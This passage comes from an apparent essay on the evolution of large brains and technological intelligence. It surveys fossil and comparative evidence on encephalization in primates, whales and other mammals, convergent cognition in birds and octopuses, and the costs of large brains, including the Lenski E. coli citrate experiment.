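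Brain mass increased on more than 80 percent of branches of the primate evolutionary tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65 percent. The growth of primate brains relative to bodies therefore wasn't just a result of shrinking bodies. Venditti and colleagues think the directional increase has lasted more than 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

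This supports Lineweaver's conclusion about mammals in general but contradicts part of his case. In his redrawn graph, the lines for prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) and for monkeys and apes are flat after they split from ours, and he takes this as evidence that selection wasn't favoring larger brains in those groups. Venditti and colleagues found sustained growth across the primates. They also found that every order had branches where relative brain size changed unusually fast, though in many groups it changed a lot without tending to increase.

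If species should count equally, as Lineweaver himself holds, a trend in rodents, carnivores and primates covers a large share of mammals, because rodents alone make up about 40 percent of living mammal species. The rodent trend is the weakest of the three, however.

This analysis doesn't settle Drake's claim, for two reasons. It reconstructs the past from living species, so it can miss changes in branches that died out. It also concerns brain size relative to body size. Mammals have tended to get heavier over time, a pattern called Cope's rule, so absolute brain size could have risen in many orders that show no trend in relative brain size. That growth may be relevant to intelligence, since absolute brain size predicts test scores better than EQ does among primates. But whales and elephants evolved very large brains without developing technology.

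### Growth within human species

The human branch is the one where everyone agrees brains grew, and fossils show in more detail how. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) asked whether brains grew within each species while it existed, or whether new species appeared with larger brains that then stayed the same size. Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees.

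Püschel and colleagues collected brain volumes for 285 fossil skulls and 431 estimates of body mass. Fossils often have uncertain ages, body masses and species names, so they made 1,000 versions of the dataset, each with different plausible values, and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees. They counted an effect as significant only if it held up in at least 95 percent of these analyses. In measuring the effect of time, they separated differences between earlier and later members of one species from differences between earlier and later species.

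Within hominin species, later skulls held larger brains. Between species, time had no significant effect once the model took account of body mass. Püschel and colleagues explain that later hominins had larger brains than early ones because brains grew gradually within each lineage, and that the gains lasted because larger-bodied species had correspondingly larger brains. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference to brain size. The researchers reject the view that brains grew in short bursts when new species appeared, with long periods of little change in between.

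The growth also sped up. Brains grew only slightly over the history of *Australopithecus africanus*, an early hominin, but faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and our own, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between how recent a species was and how fast its brain grew was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals.

This is strong evidence that brain growth in hominins was driven, but weak evidence about animals in general. Hominins are a small group of close relatives, and we study them because they include us. The acceleration may matter more for the question of inevitability. Püschel and colleagues say it fits hypotheses in which larger brains and factors such as social life, culture, technology or language reinforced each other. If so, technology was partly a cause of the large human brain, and we can't assume that brains would have kept growing in another lineage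 that didn't yet have technology.

### Dolphins and their relatives

Toothed whales are a better test of whether large brains evolve outside our own family. In *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales*, Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004) CT-scanned 66 fossil skulls to measure the space inside them. They added data on 144 modern animals to build a record covering 47 million years. They estimated the extinct animals' weight mostly from the width of the occipital condyles, the two knobs of bone where the skull meets the spine.

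The early whales in their data had EQs of about 0.3 to 0.6, well below the average for living mammals. Marino and colleagues found that EQ later increased twice. The first increase came when toothed whales appeared, around the Eocene-Oligocene boundary about 34 million years ago, and bodies became smaller at the same time. The second came with the origin of the group that includes dolphins, porpoises, belugas and narwhals, by about 15 million years ago. Modern bottlenose dolphins have an EQ of about 4.0 in the same data.

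The earlier of these increases now looks doubtful. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, point out that researchers had estimated the body mass of Eocene whales mostly from the size of the vertebrae or the length of the body, but that of later whales from the skull. EQ seems to jump at the same point as this change of method, so the change could have produced the apparent increase.

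Waugh and Thewissen recalibrated the skull method on 74 living adults from 27 species. They used it for every animal except a few fossil dolphins and their relatives, for which they kept the 2004 body masses. Some estimates changed greatly, with the Eocene whale *Dorudon atrox* falling from Marino and colleagues' 2,240 kilograms to 1,023. Many later whales came out heavier than before, and both changes narrowed the gap in EQ.

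They also corrected the brain size estimates for the part of the braincase that the brain doesn't fill. They estimate that the brains of the fossil whales they studied filled only 66 to 81 percent of the braincase. In one bowhead whale, a living species, the brain filled about a third.

These corrections place the rise in relative brain size about 5 million years earlier than people had thought, when basilosaurids, a family of fully aquatic whales, appeared. Waugh and Thewissen found no significant further increase when toothed whales evolved. But they compared only three species of earlier Eocene whales, three basilosaurid species and four early toothed whales, so they could easily have missed a real difference between the last two groups. It is more certain that the old evidence for a jump at the boundary was partly an artifact.

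Their correction doesn't eliminate the later rise in dolphins' relative brain size, but the fossils suggest that this rise then slowed down or stopped. The data of Marino and colleagues include a dolphin from about 14 million years ago with an EQ of 4.6. Converting its skull volume to brain mass with Waugh and Thewissen's formula lowers the EQ to about 3.5, still close to that of a living bottlenose dolphin. One fossil can't establish a plateau, but it shows that at least one dolphin had nearly modern relative brain size long before any hominin existed. If there were a steady tendency toward larger brains, dolphins' relative brain size should have grown considerably more since then.

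### Brains that fell behind or shrank

Relative brain size can also go down. In *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size* (2013), Montgomery and colleagues found that whale brains and bodies both tended to grow over time, but that decreases in encephalization quotient (EQ) were common. Baleen whales are the clearest example. Their bodies grew much faster than their brains, and Waugh and Thewissen note that some of them have among the lowest EQs of any mammal. The fixed exponent in the EQ formula exaggerates the decline for very large animals, but EQ still fell while brains grew.

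Mammals followed a similar pattern after the asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs. Bertrand and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, scanned fossil skulls from the Paleocene, the 10 million years after the impact. They found that relative brain size in placental mammals fell at first, because body mass grew faster than brain mass. Later, in the Eocene, several lineages separately evolved much larger brains for their size, mainly by enlarging regions that process the senses. The researchers suggest that the survivors initially did well by getting big because many ways of life were open, and that larger brains became worthwhile once competition increased.

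This is hard to reconcile with Drake's claim that mass extinctions never set back the growth of brains. He could still be right that brainier animals are more likely to survive a catastrophe, since that claim doesn't depend on how the survivors' descendants evolved. But for millions of years after the best-known mass extinction, selection favored large bodies first. The later increases fit a driven trend in some lineages under particular conditions better than a steady rise in all of them.

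In these cases brains grew more slowly than bodies, but in others the brains themselves seem to have shrunk. Safi and colleagues (2005), in *Bigger is not always better*, found that bats that fly fast in open spaces have smaller brains than their ancestors, while bats that maneuver through cluttered habitats have larger ones. A heavy brain takes energy to carry and maintain, and in the open air it may not be worth that energy. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size evolved about 2.5 times more slowly in bats than the background rate for mammals, and suggest that flight may constrain it.

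Brains may have shrunk in one branch of our own family, the small-brained *Homo floresiensis*. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain shrank by about half. Others think it descended from an earlier hominin that never had a large brain. Either way, hominin ancestry did not guarantee a large brain.

### Whether a passive trend would be enough

*Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence* (Rospars, 2013) reviewed measurements of the size of brains and of the number and size of their parts, along with trends in body size and biodiversity. Rospars concluded that evolutionary trends are real and general, and that there is no compelling argument that intelligence is extremely unlikely on a planet with life. The later results on mammals are evidence against a general trend in relative brain size. But the largest brains did get larger, whether the trend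 was passive or driven, and they may be the only ones that matter for judging whether intelligence is likely.

Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, calls this idea the diffusion hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. If brain size changes at random above a lower limit, the largest brains will tend to get larger as lineages multiply and time passes. Even if critics show that a trend is passive, it could therefore still make an intelligent species likely, though most lineages never become more intelligent.

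The model of 1,000 lineages shows why the logic is sound, but also how much depends on the brain size that intelligence requires. The table gives the chance that at least one lineage is above a given size at the end of the period, and the chance if the process runs twice as long.

| Relative brain size required, compared with the start | Chance after one period | Chance after two periods |
|---|---|---|
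| 30 times | 49% | nearly 100% |
| 90 times | 0.7% | 77% |
| 270 times | 0.002% | 7% |

Tripling the requirement from 30 to 90 times the starting value reduces the chance from about a half to less than 1 percent. Doubling the time then raises it to 77 percent. The same passive process can make the outcome almost certain or almost impossible, and nobody knows which row of the table describes intelligence. Increasing the number of lineages from a thousand to a million would raise the size of the largest brain after one period only from 30 to about 150 times the starting value.

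These numbers also depend on brains being able to keep growing without limit. If some ceiling stops every lineage at 20 times the starting value, the chance of reaching 30 times is zero no matter how much time passes. If there is no hard ceiling, but disadvantages that increase with brain size pull large-brained lineages back toward the average, the spread would eventually stop widening. Extra time would then help only by giving the lineages more separate chances to reach an extreme.

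Some evidence points to obstacles of this kind. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, flight seems to constrain brains in bats, and dolphins may have stayed near their present EQ for about 14 million years. The human lineage went well past the dolphins, so this evidence doesn't show a universal ceiling. It suggests that different ways of life impose different limits, and that only some lineages can go as far as the model allows.

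The argument also depends on a link between brain size and technology. Lineweaver thinks a high EQ may be necessary for building a radio telescope but is not sufficient, since an animal that lives underwater and has no hands may be neither able nor inclined to build one. Suppose that only one lineage in 100 has suitable limbs and a suitable habitat, regardless of brain size. Only ten of the model's 1,000 lineages would then be candidates, and many of the largest-brained animals would be excluded because, like dolphins, they lack the limbs or the habitat. The largest brain among the ten candidates would be only about 6 or 7 times the starting value.

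Diffusion also starts with animals that have brains, so at best it supports the animal claim, not the planetary one. And it doesn't fit the history of our own lineage very well. Primate brains grew on most branches of their family tree, and hominin brains grew within one species after another at an increasing rate. If culture and larger brains reinforced each other in hominins, then human-level intelligence was likely to evolve only if that feedback was likely to start. Diffusion might have given many animals brains large enough for the feedback to start, but it would not explain why it started in only one of them.

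## How often large brains and complex cognition have evolved

Conway Morris bases his case for inevitability mainly on repeated evolution. The table lists the lineages biologists cite most often as examples of complex cognition. None has technology that keeps improving without limit, so the last column gives, for each lineage, a lesser ability that researchers have also not convincingly shown in that lineage.

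| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | That ancestor's probable nervous system | Not convincingly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Less than 10 million years ago for chimpanzees and bonobos | A brain about the size of a living ape's | Tool designs that improve over many generations |
| Toothed whales | About 85 million years ago | A small brain with a simple neocortex | Making tools, as opposed to using them |
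| Elephants | At least 66 million years ago | Much the same | Making tools more elaborate than a broken-off branch |
| Crows and parrots | About 310 to 325 million years ago | A very small brain without a neocortex | Continuing improvement of tools, beyond hints of it in one crow species |
| Octopuses | About 600 million years ago | Nerve cells, but perhaps no brain | Skills passed down from generation to generation |

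### What the animals can do

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans save tools for later. Each ape entered a room with a food dispenser it couldn't yet reach, two tools that would work on the dispenser and six that wouldn't. The ape then had to leave, and the keepers removed any tools it left behind. An hour later it could come back and use the dispenser. The apes carried suitable tools out and brought them back more often than expected by chance, though they failed on many trials.

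Apes add little to a count of separate origins, however, because humans are apes and probably inherited most of the abilities they share with chimpanzees from a common ancestor. Monkeys provide better evidence of separate origins. The monkeys of the Americas split from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago, and fossil skulls suggest that early members of both groups had brains about as large for their body size as that of a tarsier, a small primate that uses no tools. Today capuchins in South America and some macaques in Asia use stones to open hard food.

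Dolphins and elephants have both passed tests of whether an animal understands that it needs a partner. Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of bottlenose dolphins to swim across a lagoon and press two underwater buttons within a second of each other. When the trainers released one dolphin up to 20 seconds after the other, the first dolphin waited for its partner before pressing.

Joshua Plotnik and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of Asian elephants a food tray with a single rope threaded around it, so the rope slipped out if only one elephant pulled. The elephants waited up to 45 seconds for a late partner and mostly didn't pull if the partner couldn't reach its end. One young elephant found she could stand on her end of the rope and let her partner do the pulling.

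Elephants evolved large brains long after their lineage separated from ours. *Moeritherium*, an early relative from about 35 million years ago, had an encephalization quotient (EQ) of only about 0.2, and the steady rise in relative brain size began about 5 million years later. The highest known EQ for the group, about 4, belongs to a dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily about half a million years ago. Its body had shrunk greatly, so its high EQ may be a poor guide to its intelligence.

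Auguste von Bayern and colleagues (2018) gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food inside and only short pieces of stick, some of them hollow. Without any training, four of the crows fitted two pieces together to make a tool long enough to push the food out. One of them later made tools from three and four pieces. Rooks, which belong to the crow family, did worse at cooperation. When Amanda Seed and colleagues (2008) gave them a rope task like the elephants', they pulled together but did not wait for a late partner.

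The best-controlled evidence for parrots comes from the kea, a New Zealand species. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) taught six kea that they could trade black tokens, but not orange ones, for food. An experimenter then took a token from each of two transparent jars, hiding one in each closed hand, and the bird chose a hand. The kea preferred the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when the other jar held more black tokens in total. When a barrier blocked off the lower part of a jar, they considered only the tokens above it.

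Parrots and crows also evolved large brains for their body size, but in different ways. Parrots' bodies shrank relative to their brains, while crows' bodies and brains both grew, but their brains grew faster.

The evidence for octopuses is weaker. Jonas Richter and colleagues (2016) trained seven octopuses to pull an L-shaped container through a tight hole in a barrier, which they could do only by turning it. The researchers then changed the container's starting position or replaced the clear barrier with an opaque one. All seven octopuses eventually solved every version. They slowed down each time the task changed and then got faster, which looks more like quick learning than insight, as some writers call it.

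Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, have passed a test of self-control. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) found that cuttlefish would give up immediate food and wait 50 to 130 seconds for food they liked better. They didn't wait when they could see the better food but never got access to it.

These experiments used few animals, and most species took different tests, so the results aren't enough to rank the lineages. They also show that complex cognition consists of several abilities that don't always evolve together. Elephants cooperate well but make only simple tools, while some crows make excellent tools but are poor at waiting for a better reward. The number of times complex cognition has evolved therefore depends on how many of these abilities a lineage must have to qualify.

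### What repetition rules out

A fair count of how often complex cognition has evolved should leave out our own lineage. We would find it there even if most planets with animals never produced it, because otherwise we would not be here to look. Our existence didn't require complex cognition in other lineages, such as those of crows and octopuses, so finding it there would be surprising if it were that rare.

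A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Let λ be the average number of lineages, apart from the observers' own, that evolve complex cognition on a planet that has animals. If each origin is independent of the others, the number on a given planet follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent rare events:

P(at least k origins) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

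| Average number of other origins (λ) | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.005% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 13 million |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 56% |

If toothed whales, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses are five separate cases, the last column applies, and the view that complex cognition needs an extraordinary accident is practically ruled out. But this conclusion holds only for evolution that starts from animals with nerve cells, as all five lineages did. The number of cases doesn't show how hard it was for such animals to evolve.

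All five origins occurred on one planet. If Earth is unusually good for large-brained animals, perhaps because food is plentiful, λ could be high here and low elsewhere. The formula also assumes that the origins are independent.

### Lineweaver's objection

Lineweaver denies that convergent lineages are independent. He argues that two lineages cannot converge by more than they first diverged, and he applies this principle to the eye. The lineages that evolved eyes shared their ancestry for about 3,500 million years and were then separate for about 500 million, so they were independent for only about 12 percent of their past (500 / 4,000). Their common ancestor had already evolved the biochemistry for detecting light. Lineweaver compares the lineages to inventors working in the same workshop with the same tools.

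Lineweaver makes the same argument about brains. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans already had a head, a small brain and a long history of genes that adjusted the brain's development, which he calls "toggle switches". About 2,000 species descend from the dolphins' side of the split. They all inherited these switches and faced varied environments, so we should expect a few to evolve larger brains. Extraterrestrials would not have inherited the switches. On this view, dolphins are evidence of what mammals' genes can easily do, but not evidence about life elsewhere.

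The 12 percent figure is a weak measure of independence, though, because it gives a year of microbial evolution the same weight as a year in which animals had brains. The next table applies Lineweaver's method to three of the cases, then repeats the calculation starting about 600 million years ago, roughly when nervous systems appeared.

| Compared with humans | Years apart | Share of 4 billion years | Share of the last 600 million years |
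|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 85 million | 2% | 14% |
| Crows and parrots | 310 million | 8% | 52% |
| Octopuses | 600 million | 15% | 100% |

How much shared history to count depends on the claim. For the claim that any living planet will probably produce intelligence, all of it counts, so Lineweaver's objection is very strong. He adds that plants and fungi, our closest relatives outside the animals, have never evolved heads, and he thinks animals evolved them only once. If we start from animals that have nervous systems, the 3 billion years of shared microbial history are part of the starting point, and the last column of the table is the better guide.

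Even on that timescale, the objection reduces the count. The dolphin and elephant lineages evolved larger versions of a brain they had inherited. Mahon finds that the main cells of the neocortex, their electrical properties and the circuits they form are remarkably consistent across placental mammals and marsupials. We are mammals too, so we were bound to find this type of brain on our planet. The other mammals therefore show that brains like our ancestors' are easy to enlarge, but not that such brains evolve easily in the first place.

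Without the mammals, at most two cases remain, birds and octopuses, if we count crows and parrots together because they inherited the same kind of brain. If λ were 0.01, the chance of two cases would be 1 in 20,000. The chance of one would be 1 in 100, and if only octopuses counted, that one case would be the animal with the least evidence of the five. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether birds inherited the circuits they think with from the same ancestor as mammals.

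### How bird and mammal brains develop

Birds and mammals both process sensory information in the pallium, a part of the brain that forms the neocortex in mammals and looks very different in birds. In both groups, the information passes through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives input from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, the second combines information, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. Biologists have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited this chain from a common ancestor or each evolved their own. Three research groups published studies on this question in Science in February 2025, comparing the pallium in birds and mammals.

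In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, then looked at where the neurons born at each stage ended up. In the bird structure that biologists most often compare with the neocortex, the neurons that receive input from the thalamus formed first, whereas in mice other neurons do. The last neurons to form in mice combine information, while the last to form in this part of the chick brain don't join the circuit.

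The chick's circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium, one that in mammals mostly forms the amygdala and areas that process smell. Geckos have both types of circuit, one developing much like a mouse's and the other much like a chick's.

The groups also compared which genes the cells use. Neurons are broadly either excitatory, stimulating other cells, or inhibitory, quieting them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the inhibitory neurons of chicks and mice closely resemble each other, but that most of the excitatory neurons, which form the three-part chain, do not. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, likewise found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with other land vertebrates. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals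 similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and found great similarity between birds and mammals in inhibitory neurons and in cells other than neurons.

This partly supports Lineweaver's argument, because birds and mammals inherited some of the same parts. But they seem to have evolved the circuits separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the studies as the best evidence yet that the pathways behind intelligence evolved independently in the two groups.

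There are two reasons to be more cautious. First, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that circuits inherited from a common ancestor must develop in the same order and from the same region. Other researchers compare the genes that mature cells use, and would accept two cells as versions of the same type even if they grew in different places. Second, researchers still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes.

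The studies also used chicks, geckos and mice, which aren't known for high intelligence. They concern sensory circuits that ordinary birds have, so they don't show how crows and parrots became more intelligent than other birds. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, addresses that question more directly. It lists features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved separately in birds and mammals, including a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information. If brains as different as those of birds and mammals needed the same features, there may be few ways for complex cognition to evolve.

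Birds look like a largely, though not completely, separate case. That leaves close to two good cases outside our own group, with dolphins and elephants as weaker support.

### Minds and cumulative culture

The philosopher Russell Powell has tried to work out which repeated outcomes count against Gould's view that a replay of life would turn out very differently. In a 2015 paper, he and Carlos Mariscal distinguished true convergence from parallel evolution, in which related lineages make the same change because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Parallel changes don't refute Gould, since the shared machinery might itself have been an accident. This argument is close to Lineweaver's objection, but it allows some repeated outcomes to count as evidence against Gould.

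In his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell argues that minds evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) and in cephalopods such as octopuses. He uses "mind" to mean, roughly, a nervous system that combines information from the senses into a single picture of the world and uses it to guide action. Many animals that meet this standard fall well short of complex cognition.

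But Powell does not extend this conclusion to cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the last one's improvements and adds its own. Only humans have it in an open-ended form, and he thinks it depends so heavily on accidents that it is unlikely to arise even on worlds with complex brains, social life and intelligence.

He is right to treat complex cognition and cumulative culture separately, but his evidence for the negative claim about culture is weaker. Outside our own lineage, Earth has about five cases of complex cognition and none of open-ended cumulative culture. Even if planets averaged one such additional case of culture each, the same Poisson formula gives a 37 percent chance that a given planet would have none. Finding none on one planet is therefore compatible with such culture being either extremely rare or fairly common.

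### How recently complex cognition appeared

The paleontologist Giovanni Mussini is much more optimistic about the same record. In 2023 he argued that cumulative culture rests on several preconditions, mainly general intelligence, social life, tool use and socially learned traditions. He counts at least eight lineages in which these evolved: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Animals existed for more than 400 million years without any such lineage, and then all eight appeared within about the last 100 million years, in what he calls a cognitive explosion.

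The octopus looks like an exception. Lineweaver pointed out that octopuses had evolved separately from us for about 600 million years and were still nowhere near building a radio telescope. Mussini replies that there were no octopuses for most of that time. The nautilus, a distant relative that kept its shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain, and the vampire squid, an early branch of the octopus lineage, has a small, smooth one. The folded brains of some living octopuses therefore probably evolved late, so octopuses have had much less time to develop technology than Lineweaver suggests.

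Mussini considers whether a change in the environment set off the explosion and finds no single change that fits. Global cooling might have helped large-brained animals shed heat, for example, but parrots probably became clever in the tropics, before the main cooling. He prefers an extension of the diffusion model, in which relative brain size changes at random while the number of species grows exponentially. More and more lineages then reach high values, most of them late. This explanation requires that the number of species kept growing exponentially, which many paleontologists dispute.

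Mussini also relies on a graph that Dale Russell published in 1983, in which the highest EQ doubles about every 51 million years. But its most recent points include *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and modern humans, so relying on it partly repeats the mistake of measuring a general trend by our own ancestry.

Mussini concludes from this record that once a planet has animals, technological intelligence will probably follow. The last step to technological intelligence took our lineage less than 10 million years, while earlier major transitions were hundreds of millions of years apart. It also happened early in the period when it was possible. Clever, social, tool-using animals have existed for about 100 million years and could exist for perhaps 1,300 million in total. If the last step were extremely unlikely, then on a planet where it did happen, it would be about equally likely to happen at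 any time in that period, with about an 8 percent chance of happening in the first 100 million years. The early timing is therefore modest evidence for Mussini's conclusion, though it depends on uncertain estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable.

The other lineages have not developed technology. The relevant groups of parrots go back roughly 30 million years, New World monkeys 20, Old World monkeys 17, dolphins 15, elephants 8 and modern crows 5, for a combined 95 million years. If such lineages develop technology at a constant rate, this record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above once per 32 million years.

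If six such lineages survive for another 800 million years, they would produce about 48 more technological species at a rate of one success per lineage every 100 million years, but would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing even one at a rate of one every 100 billion years. The record of the six lineages is consistent with either rate. Mussini accepts that the last step could still be very hard if the real obstacle is some uniquely human trait such as language.

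### Which claim the cases support

The repeated cases support only the middle of the thesis's three factors, the probability that complex cognition evolves once nervous systems exist. Octopuses and birds suggest that this probability is likely fairly high, at least for animals with nervous systems like those on Earth. Mammals also show that a lineage with a neocortex can enlarge that structure fairly easily.

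That meets one of the two requirements of the animal claim (that technological intelligence is likely once animals with nervous systems exist). It doesn't help meet the further requirement of the planetary claim, because all these lineages inherited their nerve cells from the same early animals. It also doesn't support the last-step claim.

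## Why technological intelligence appeared only once

Several groups of animals evolved complex cognition, but only the human lineage evolved technological intelligence. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that a trait can be unique without being hard to evolve, so uniqueness alone does not show that this last step was extremely improbable. The first lineage to acquire a trait may have kept others from doing so, or several lineages may have acquired it and all but one disappeared without leaving evidence. They apply this argument to the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*, and also propose that Earth's environment became suitable for humans only recently.

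Other biologists think that high intelligence usually costs an animal more than it gains. That makes four explanations, and more than one of them could be true:

- Improbable innovation: technology required a rare change, or a rare series of changes.
- Cost: more intelligence rarely repays the energy, slow growth and parental care it requires.
- Preemption: the first technological species blocks later ones or eliminates its rivals.
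- Lost evidence: technological intelligence evolved more than once, but the other cases left no trace that anyone has recognized.

### Improbable innovation

Biologists have rerun the evolution of bacteria, which they can't do with humans. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor, and researchers have moved a sample of each into fresh medium every day since. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which they normally can't eat when oxygen is present. The citrate is there only because the medium follows a 1950 recipe designed for a different kind of experiment.

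*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that cells in one population began to use the citrate after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years. By 33,000 generations, their descendants dominated that population. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) notes that no further cases have appeared in another 20 years of the experiment.

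Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, considered two reasons for the long delay before the bacteria evolved to use citrate. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations. The lab keeps frozen samples of its bacteria, so he could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. If citrate use needed only one rare mutation, every restart should have had about the same chance of success.

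He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which puts the rate at which it evolves the ability below about one in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95 percent confidence. He also found none among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the ability significantly more often, so he concluded that earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve.

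The genetic change was fairly simple. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. An accidental duplication placed a second copy next to DNA that is active in oxygen. This let cells use a small part of the citrate, and a later mutation affecting another transport protein let them use all of it.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues tested whether the duplication would have helped earlier. They engineered its equivalent into the ancestor and into 23 strains from later generations. It seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent, close to the smallest difference they could detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent.

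Leon and colleagues think early cells with the duplication would have lost out to cells whose mutations helped them more by improving growth on glucose. Further adaptation then produced strains in which the duplication was harmful. Citrate use could take hold only after later mutations had removed the harm and competition had slowed. By then a cell with an advantage of about 2 percent could survive long enough for its descendants to increase that advantage.

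Something similar could have kept other animals from developing technology. Each step toward it had to help an animal survive or reproduce right away, and had to compete with changes such as stronger jaws or faster growth. Some of those changes could have made later steps toward technology harder. Language is one candidate for the rare change. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language depended on several capacities, each with its own evolutionary history. The combination could be rare even if each capacity were common.

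The experiment also shows how misleading a single success can be. A biologist who saw only the successful flask might conclude that citrate use was bound to evolve because the food was there. Even with all twelve flasks, the result is compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 percent for each population. We have only one planet from which to judge the odds of technological intelligence, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed to evolve.

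An innovation's rarity also depends on the environment. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some of which took the first steps toward using citrate within about 12 generations. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks had less to gain from citrate because they got glucose every day. Similarly, technological intelligence might be improbable in the environments Earth's animals have lived in but not in every possible environment.

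The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has identified the rare change. Mills and colleagues point out that nearly all the abilities that seem necessary for technology, including tool use, abstraction and passing on learned behavior, exist to some degree in other animals. This makes a single rare mutation less plausible, though a rare combination remains possible. Until someone identifies the change, calling it improbable adds little to the observation that it happened once.

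### Cost

The human brain takes about 20 percent of the energy an adult's body uses at rest, ten times its share of body mass. Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at around age five the brain takes about 43 percent of a child's total daily energy, and that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most energy. In foraging societies, children typically eat more food than they bring in until their late teens, so adults have to provide the rest.

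The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, adds less obvious disadvantages. An animal that learns spends time gathering information when it could be eating, and it makes mistakes until it has learned. Some cactus bees, in her example, feed from a single species of cactus and recognize its flowers by instinct. Bumblebees can learn to get food from almost any flower, but a beginner may spend a long time working out what a flower is. If the environment stays the same for many generations, instinct takes less time and leads to fewer mistakes. If it changes so fast that past experience is useless, learning doesn't help either.

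The most direct evidence that larger brains have biological drawbacks comes from a breeding experiment. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and after two generations the groups differed in relative brain size by about 9 percent. Large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling numbers apart, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring in their first brood. The experiment shows a tradeoff within one species, but it doesn't show that the same tradeoff stopped apes or crows from evolving technological intelligence.

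The evidence from comparisons between species is more mixed. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors freed energy for larger brains by evolving smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested it in 2011 on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After they corrected for lean body mass, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. They did tend to have less body fat, which suggests that fat reserves and large brains are alternative protections against starvation.

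A lineage can also support a larger brain by taking in more energy. Pontzer and colleagues found in 2016 that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, adjusted for body size. The whole human brain uses roughly 300 a day. The energy demand of a large brain is therefore a real constraint but not a fixed barrier, because a species can meet it by finding richer food or getting more help raising its young.

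Arguments based on the time and energy that intelligence requires fit a wider pattern. In *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, Vermeij (2015) examined 32 kinds of organism that have never evolved among the eukaryotes and concluded that most such limits reflect limited time and energy, and that none is absolute. Such constraints would make technological intelligence uncommon, but they don't explain why humans were the exception.

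Dornhaus thinks the usual explanations fail. If life on the African savanna made high intelligence worthwhile, it should have done the same for some of the many other large mammals there. Early humans also did not become noticeably more numerous as their brains expanded, and they may even have come close to dying out. Great intelligence eventually proved enormously useful, but natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that will arrive a million years later.

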